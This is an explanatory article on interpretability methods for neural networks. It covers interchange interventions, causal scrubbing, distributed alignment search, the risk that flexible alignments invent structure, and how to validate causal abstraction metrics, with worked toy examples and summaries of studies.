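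The high-level model is a chain $A \to B \to C$ in which $B$ copies $A$ and $C$ copies $B$. Someone mistakenly aligns $A$ with $x_2$ but correctly aligns $B$ with $u$ and $C$ with the output.

| Input | Intervention | Network ($x_2$, $u$, output) | High-level model ($A$, $B$, $C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0) | Set $u$ and $B$ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
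| (1,1) | Set $u$ and $B$ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree perfectly, so the explanation passes every test on the inputs that occur. But its claim that $x_2$ causes the answer is false. The last row shows the mistake, but it requires an input from outside the set.

This explanation gives the right answers for those two inputs but predicts the wrong answer for (1,0). That error matters because people study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do with inputs they haven't tried.

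A better reply is to keep the explanation but state that it applies only when $x_1 = x_2$. Networks sometimes learn rules that work only for typical inputs, and an explanation restricted to those inputs can still be useful. With this condition, the explanation's predictions are safe, but it still gives the wrong cause.

No finite set of inputs fully removes the problem. For any network and an explanation that fits it on some set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one further input. Any method therefore has to assume something about how networks treat untested inputs. This makes the puzzle less of an objection to causal abstraction in particular, but it is still a reason to be careful about grouping, which discards inputs.

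*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally defines this weaker kind of test. Its interchange abstraction requires the high-level and low-level models to agree only on states that arise from the low-level model, because researchers may be unable to check arbitrary ones. If two quantities always go together in those states, the test can't separate them.

This happened in the logic task, where $o_3$ and $o_5$ are always equal among the inputs with $o_4$ false. Li and colleagues could identify the variable as $o_3$ only because they had inputs from the other group.

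The same thing could happen in the addition task with the 100 inputs in which $Y=Z$. With (4,2,2) as the base and (3,9,9) as the source, the XY model and the XZ model both predict 12 + 2 = 14. They agree on every pair of these inputs, so we could not learn from a perfect clique which two numbers the network adds first. Changing the base to (4,2,8) distinguishes the models, because the XY model then predicts 20 and the XZ model still predicts 14.

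### New inputs and swaps between groups

Testing on held-out inputs deals with the selection problem. The experimenter forms the groups on one sample, writes down a rule for membership, applies the rule to fresh inputs and runs new interventions among those it selects. In the random graph, no rule could pick out new members that do better than average, so the IIA would drop from 100% in the original group of 15 to about 50% among the new inputs.

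The new interventions are stronger evidence than the accuracy of the rule. The entity-list task is the only one for which Li and colleagues report interchange results on the inputs their classifiers select. For the cities, they report only the classifier's accuracy, which could be just as high if the subspace had no effect.

Fresh inputs are no help against trivial agreement either. "English-speaking cities" is a rule that generalises perfectly, and an inert subspace will pass on every new pair that it selects. Here the experimenter needs swaps between groups, because only those have a predicted change. The result is more useful if one records the wrong answers too. Suppose the base is about London and the source about Madrid:

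| Llama's answer after the swap | What it suggests about the subspace |
|---|---|
| English | It has no effect on the language |
| Spanish | It carries the language |
| Something else | The swap disturbs the computation without transferring the language |

An interchange graph records both the first and third outcomes as a missing link. Li and colleagues found few successes between the English and Spanish groups, but they don't say which wrong answers Llama gave. If most of them were the base's own language, the subspace would have almost no effect on Llama's answers.

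Swaps between groups also add back the inputs that restriction removed, so they help with the third problem, unless two quantities vary together across the entire dataset. Separating those quantities requires writing new inputs, such as (1,0) in the small example.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions replace one quantity and leave the rest of the run alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) replaces everything that can be replaced under the hypothesis. It takes activations that supposedly carry some quantity from another input with the same value of that quantity, and takes activations that supposedly don't matter from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

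The addition network could serve as an example. Suppose we claim that one subspace at layer 7 carries $X+Y$, a second carries $Z$, and nothing else there matters. To scrub the input (4,2,8), we could assemble the layer from other inputs:

1. Take the first subspace from (5,1,3), where $X+Y$ is also 6.
2. Take the second subspace from (9,9,8), where $Z$ is also 8.
3. Take everything else from a random input, such as (7,3,10).

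The output should still be 14. If the network had already computed the total and stored it outside both subspaces, the output would be 20, the total of the random input.

Scrubbing catches inert sites, even though the answer is supposed to stay the same. In an ordinary interchange intervention, an inert site passes because the real information remains in the parts we don't change. Scrubbing overwrites those parts too, so the answer changes. The random inputs must come from the whole dataset. If we scrubbed London using only other English-speaking cities, Llama would answer "English" no matter where the information was.

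The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards. It picks a suitable replacement for each part of the network that feeds into the current one, then does the same for the parts that feed into those. One run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. Researchers then average the network's loss over many runs and express it on a scale where 100% is the loss of the original network and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

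Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The basic claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check whether the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closed ones, and the third checks the nesting. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with an added claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% with a claim about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so there are more chances to find a mistake.

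A second experiment shows how scores can guide changes to a hypothesis. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. In a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis about how these heads work recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow information to arrive by more routes, and treat three earlier heads separately. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

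Scrubbing cannot solve the restricted-input problem. If two features always go together in the dataset, they permit the same replacements, so scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. In the small example, any two inputs with the same $x_2$ also have the same $x_1$. Redwood Research also warns that a false hypothesis can score too well. Some networks have parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those parts only hurt performance, so scrubbing them away can improve it and hide the fact that the hypothesis leaves them out. This can happen within a group, because the group may contain only inputs where the rule applies.

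One member of the team later wrote that the main contribution had been negative results, which persuaded the team to stop working on interpretability. The researcher also thinks that nobody has explained a non-toy network very faithfully, and that methods should be shown to work on practical tasks. A reply to the review agreed that scores are often poor, but noted that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well.

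### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing where a network stores the variables of a causal model helps predict when it will answer wrongly on unfamiliar inputs.

One of their five tasks uses sentences with two names. After "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to", the answer should be "Mary". The high-level model has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name. If the network gets a sentence with names from another language, counterfactual simulation can help us decide whether to trust its answer. The method copies the variable from the new sentence into runs on familiar sentences that the network handles correctly. If the network then picks the name in the position the high-level model predicts,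 the new sentence probably set the variable correctly, and the network's answer to it is more likely to be right. The score is the average success over many familiar sentences.

Value probing, a method that needs less computation, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with the network's own confidence and with classifiers trained on activations chosen without a causal model. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made the inputs unfamiliar by adding typos, changing the language or rewording the prompt.

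The measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the ten unfamiliar settings. In the price task, the model has to decide whether an amount lies in a given range, and the last task tests whether the model follows an instruction.

| Change to the inputs | Counterfactual simulation | Best score from the network's confidence |
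|---|---|---|
| Names in another language | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a distracting passage | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Longer prompts in the instruction task | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smallest where the causal model was least complete. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, which covers subjects as different as algebra and international law, so a single causal model for all of them can represent little more than the fact that each question has several options. On familiar MMLU questions, the network's own confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation, at 0.810 against 0.785.

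Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with IIA. Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but still predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network easily computes the quantities these activations represent, whether its final answer is right or wrong.

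This experiment used one causal model per task and didn't divide the inputs. Applying it to groups would require only one change, which is to keep the inputs that the network answers wrongly. Li and colleagues discard these, but keeping them would make it possible to test whether their groups can be used to predict the network's errors. If the positional hypothesis correctly describes how Gemma handles questions about the ends of a list, then a failure to transfer the position from a new prompt should be a sign that Gemma has misread that prompt.

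### Different circuits for different inputs

Even if each group passes these checks, two groups with different explanations may still share a mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this for circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A circuit is a small set of a network's connections that can reproduce most of the network's performance on a task.

The task is to copy from a sequence, so after a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C, the network should continue with D. Makou and colleagues divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the network's training text, and added a control condition that mixes words from all four bands in their natural proportions. The rule for the answer is the same in all five conditions. They found each circuit with an automated method that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output.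 They repeated this three times for each of five Pythia models in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits differed between bands, and in the four larger models, rare words produced slightly larger circuits. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appear under all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added connections served that band in particular, they should improve accuracy more on that band than on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred to the other bands.

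A negative result like this needs proof that the method can find a difference when there is one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten networks learned both rules, and in six of those, switching off components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network. The third row of the table gives the average for these six.

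| Networks | Overlap of circuits from the same condition | Overlap of circuits from different conditions | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two-rule transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest Pythia model, two searches on the same band had an overlap of only 38.5%, hardly more than searches on different bands. Most of the apparent specialisation therefore comes from the search finding one of several sets of connections that work. When the rules actually differed, overlap and transfer both fell sharply.

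Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions between bands. In the four larger models, these succeeded at least 94% of the time, and mixing bands changed the IIA by no more than 0.004. Every such swap should change the answer, so trivial agreement does not inflate these results. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where copying activations may only transfer a finished answer. Two bands could compute the answer differently and still store it in the same form, so the transfer of connections is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

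The test could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and it could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same broad transfer, although one of the five models kept a significant advantage of 1.9 points on its own band.

Groups of inputs need the same test. One would apply the alignment found for each group's causal model to every other group and look for a collapse like the one in the two-rule networks.

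Inputs could also fall into different groups because the network processes some of them later than others, even if the mechanism is the same. Makou and colleagues found that the network's prediction settles after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. A graph drawn at a single layer between those ranges would separate the two kinds of word, although both go through the same steps. In the addition network, repeating the grouping at layers 6 and 8 would help show whether some inputs at layer 7 are just at an earlier stage of the same computation.

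## How much the search for an alignment can invent

An interchange graph depends on the alignment as well as on the network. Before any links are drawn, distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts its directions to make as many swaps as possible succeed. A more flexible search makes more swaps succeed, and the number can keep rising even after the search has found all the structure in the network.

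### Alignments without limits

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any reversible function may take the place of the rotation in DAS. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes every possible interchange intervention on every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
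3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network ten times and found no two inputs with the same activations.

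The proof constructs the alignment, as an absurd algorithm for the addition task illustrates. Let $P$ record whether the total is odd or even. The algorithm returns the total $t$ if $t$ agrees with $P$, and $33 - t$ if it doesn't. In an ordinary run they always agree, so the answer is right. Suppose the base is (4,2,8), with a total of 14, and the source is (3,9,5), with a total of 17. Copying $P$ from the source into the base run makes $P$ odd, so the algorithm returns 33 − 14 = 19.

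To align this with the network, we can first recode the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the input, like a serial number. Copying one coordinate from the run on (3,9,5) into the run on (4,2,8) then gives a mixture, with the serial number of (3,9,5) in that coordinate and the serial number of (4,2,8) in all the others. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so we can choose which activations it stands for, including ones that make the network output 19. For the XY model, which predicts 20, we would choose activations that make the network output 20. In both cases the alignment does the calculation and the network only outputs the result.

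### Alignments for untrained networks

The theorem shows that such an alignment exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing flexibility. The simplest kind assigns variables to whole neurons, the next is linear, as in DAS, and the most flexible is an invertible neural network.

The first test used the hierarchical equality task and a three-layer network that answered over 99% of inputs correctly. With linear alignments, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the variables that record whether each pair matches dropped in the third layer. With non-linear alignments, it was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of these variables depends on the type of alignment used. The most flexible alignment still reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

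One hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first shape, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of alignment, although a perfect alignment should exist according to the theorem. The alignment network was probably too small to memorise a large number of swaps. It got over 99% right when trained on 1,000 swaps, but never more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million.

The second experiment used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the network has to name the receiver. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but non-linear alignments reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training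 steps, but an eight-layer alignment was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it began. An alignment can therefore learn to do a task that the network can't. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

In those experiments the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the sentences used to train the alignment. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model with separate sets of names:

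| Network | Alignment | Same names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Trained | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | Linear | Nearly perfect | Reasonably high |

The alignment found on the untrained network had learned something about particular names. An experimenter who tested it on new sentences but not new names would have missed this and reported a perfect result for a network with random weights.

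### What a linear alignment assumes

A linear alignment can't use the construction in the proof. Once DAS has chosen its directions, the formula for the swap determines the new activations for every pair of inputs, so the result can't be chosen separately for each mixture to make it convenient. This is consistent with the experiments, in which linear IIA rose roughly in step with Pythia's own accuracy during training, while non-linear IIA was high throughout.

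Linear alignments still have a good deal of freedom if they use many directions. Choosing 256 directions out of 4,608, as in the addition network, means setting about 256 × 4,352 = 1.1 million independent numbers, which is more than the task's 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs. In the logic task, DAS chose one direction out of 768, which meant setting 767 numbers. Two linear searches can therefore differ in freedom by a factor of more than a thousand. Sutter and colleagues also note that earlier researchers, including those who introduced DAS, sometimes got scores above chance on random networks.

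The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace of their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions, and others that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. DAS can handle a circle, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions are enough to copy it, but it has trouble when the way a network encodes one variable depends on the value of another.

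Suppose a network has two true-or-false variables, $A$ and $B$, and outputs $2A + B$. One neuron holds $A$, and the other holds 1 if $A$ and $B$ differ and 0 if they are the same. To test $B$, we copy the second neuron from source to base:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=0$, $B=0$ | $A=0$, $B=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A=0$, $B=0$ | $A=1$, $B=1$ | 1 | 0 |

The swap works whenever the two inputs have the same $A$ and fails otherwise. The interchange graph would split into two disconnected cliques, even though the network treats every input the same way. A non-linear alignment that first decodes $B$ would make every swap succeed and leave a single group. So an alignment that is too limited can create groups that don't reflect any difference in the network, and one that is too flexible can create false agreement.

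Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Their results lead them to favour linear alignments, because linear IIA tracks what the network can do, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. They recommend linear alignments to researchers who have a reason to expect linear codes. Other researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

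### The dispute over subspace interventions

An earlier dispute concerned linear alignments. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that copying a subspace can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the variable the experimenter has in mind. They called this an interpretability illusion.

The addition task gives a small example. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the network's output is $a + b + 2d$:

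| Neuron | What it holds | Base (4,2,8) | Source (3,9,5) | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $X$ | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $b$ | $Y+Z$ | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| $c$ | $X+Y$ | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| $d$ | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Output | | 14 | 17 | 20 |

This network adds $Y$ and $Z$ first. It also computes $X+Y$ in neuron $c$, but the rest of the network doesn't use that neuron. Neuron $d$ could affect the output but never does, because it is 0 for every input.

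Now we copy the direction made of equal parts of $c$ and $d$. The source has a higher value than the base along this direction, and copying it adds 3 to each neuron. This activates neuron $d$, which raises the output by 6, to 20, as the XY model predicts. The model's predictions hold for every pair of inputs, so the XY model has an IIA of 100%. The YZ model also has an IIA of 100%, with neuron $b$ as its alignment. All 1,000 inputs form a clique in both graphs, so no division into groups would reveal that one of the explanations is wrong.

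Copying the two parts separately reveals it. Copying $c$ alone leaves the output at 14 because nothing uses $c$, and copying $d$ alone also leaves it at 14 because $d$ is 0 in the source too. Only copying the combination works, because it uses the information in $c$ to set $d$, which affects the output but carries no information of its own.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind DAS, replied in 2024. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and are not necessarily a basic flaw, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how causality is defined. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the version of the original critique that appeared at a 2024 conference.

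In this example, the direction made of $c$ and $d$ counts as a variable for $X+Y$ if a variable is anything that has the predicted effect when an experimenter sets it. Someone who only wants to control the network's output could use that direction. But it plays no part in how the network gets from (4,2,8) to 14, which an explanation of the network's algorithm should describe. The objection therefore holds for such explanations, and a researcher who finds a direction with DAS should check that it also affects the answer in ordinary runs.

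### Several explanations for one small network

Restricting alignments to whole neurons, with no directions to train, would rule out the combination of $c$ and $d$, but it still doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, two algorithms had a total of 159 perfect alignments with the "exclusive or" network. That network has two hidden layers of three neurons, which is small enough for researchers to try every set of neurons.

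One of the two algorithms checks whether at least one input is true and whether at least one is false, then combines the results with "and". The other checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then combines the results with "or". When both inputs are true, the first algorithm has one true intermediate value and one false, whereas both of the second algorithm's are false. The paper treats such explanations as incompatible because they give different steps for the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

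Working in the opposite direction gave no clearer answer. The researchers looked for parts of the network that compute "exclusive or" by themselves, and found 85 that do so with perfect accuracy. They also found that a single part can have more than one valid interpretation.

A task with four combinations of true and false gives algorithms few chances to disagree after a swap, so larger tasks should rule out more candidates. Still, the example proves that a perfect IIA isn't enough in general. One response the paper considers is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, rather than require a unique one, which would make both algorithms acceptable. That standard would not suit a combined model, though, because the claim that a network adds $X$ and $Y$ first for some inputs and $Y$ and $Z$ first for others means little if both explanations are acceptable for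 all of them.

### Testing the tests on systems with a known structure

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a language model, so it is hard to tell how often a measure such as IIA gives a wrong explanation a high score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems with accepted explanations, including a gas of particles, a population of predators and prey, the 6502 microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program. For each system, they wrote the correct explanation and alignment by hand, then made versions that were wrong in a known way. They compared how well more than thirty measures separate the right explanations from the wrong ones.

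Measures based on interventions did best overall, but IIA detected the errors in only two of six small tests designed to contain subtle ones. One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so an error in an intermediate variable can go unnoticed. It also doesn't intervene on any part of the system that the alignment leaves out.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure they call the causal abstraction error (CAE), which detected all six. It sets high-level variables to random values, puts the low-level system into a state that stands for those values, and measures how far the two models then disagree:

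$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},\ \tau(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $i$ is a random intervention on the low-level system, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the high-level model, $\tau$ translates low-level states into high-level ones as before, and $D$ is the size of the disagreement. Some interventions also overwrite parts of the system that the alignment leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, overwriting them shouldn't change the translated result. Without this check, CAE missed two of the six errors.

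Such a check would expose the false XY alignment in the four-neuron example. That alignment leaves out $a$ and $b$, which carry the whole answer, so overwriting them changes the output. However, the result of the check depends on the replacement values. Méloux and colleagues overwrite continuous quantities with random noise, which would also disturb neuron $d$ and make the correct YZ explanation fail. Using values from other real inputs would leave $d$ at 0. Méloux and colleagues report a similar side effect in one of their six tests, where the check raised the error of the correct explanation and made the wrong one harder to pick out.

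The check also requires an explanation to cover everything that matters in a layer. In the addition task, the XY model has an alignment for $X+Y$ but none for $Z$, so overwriting the rest of the layer would destroy $Z$ and change the answer even if the network did add $X$ and $Y$ first. Using CAE would require first finding directions for $Z$ too, as would causal scrubbing.

For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation nearly every time. Rarer errors take proportionally more tests to detect. If an explanation fails on 1% of random tests, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, regardless of the size of the network.

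These results are about judging an existing alignment. Méloux and colleagues say that CAE alone doesn't stop a researcher from making an alignment complicated enough to pass, and all of their correct alignments were simple ones made by hand. A low CAE is therefore weaker evidence that an alignment is correct if it was found by a long search, particularly one designed to minimise CAE.

### Giving a rival the same search

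Grouping adds to the freedom already available in choosing an alignment. Suppose a search produces an alignment for a false hypothesis, and 60% of swaps succeed. An IIA of 60% would persuade few people. But if the failures all involve the same inputs, the grouping algorithm would return an explanation with perfect faithfulness and a strength of 77%, the square root of 60%.

Training a new alignment inside each group, in case one trained on all inputs does not suit that group, would make this problem worse. The smaller the group, the easier it is to memorise. A group of 100 inputs allows only 9,900 swaps, and the alignment network that failed to learn 1.28 million swaps learned 1,000 easily.

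A fair test gives the same freedom to an explanation that ought to fail:

1. Divide the inputs into three parts. Train the alignment on the first, form the groups and write down a rule for membership on the second, and run new swaps on the third.
2. Do the same for a rival hypothesis, with the same layer, number of directions, training time and method of grouping.
3. Do the same for an untrained network of the same design.

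The evidence for the hypothesis is how much better its groups do on the third part than those of the rival and the untrained network. This comparison has to include the inputs that a network answers wrongly, because excluding them would leave almost no inputs for the untrained network.

Pîslar and colleagues ran the same search for seven causal models at each layer, and in the middle layers the XY model had a higher IIA than YZ and XZ. This comparison is stronger evidence for the XY model than its IIA alone, because the search used the same number of directions for all three. Running the search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small would show how much of the remaining score the search can produce on its own.

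The names experiment suggests how to divide the inputs. Each number has only ten possible values, so a random division would put every number, and nearly every combination of $X$ and $Y$, in all three parts. It would be better to keep some combinations out of the first part. If the directions really carry $X+Y$, a source that begins with 5 and 7 should work as well as one that begins with 3 and 9, even if the search used no inputs that begin with 5 and 7.
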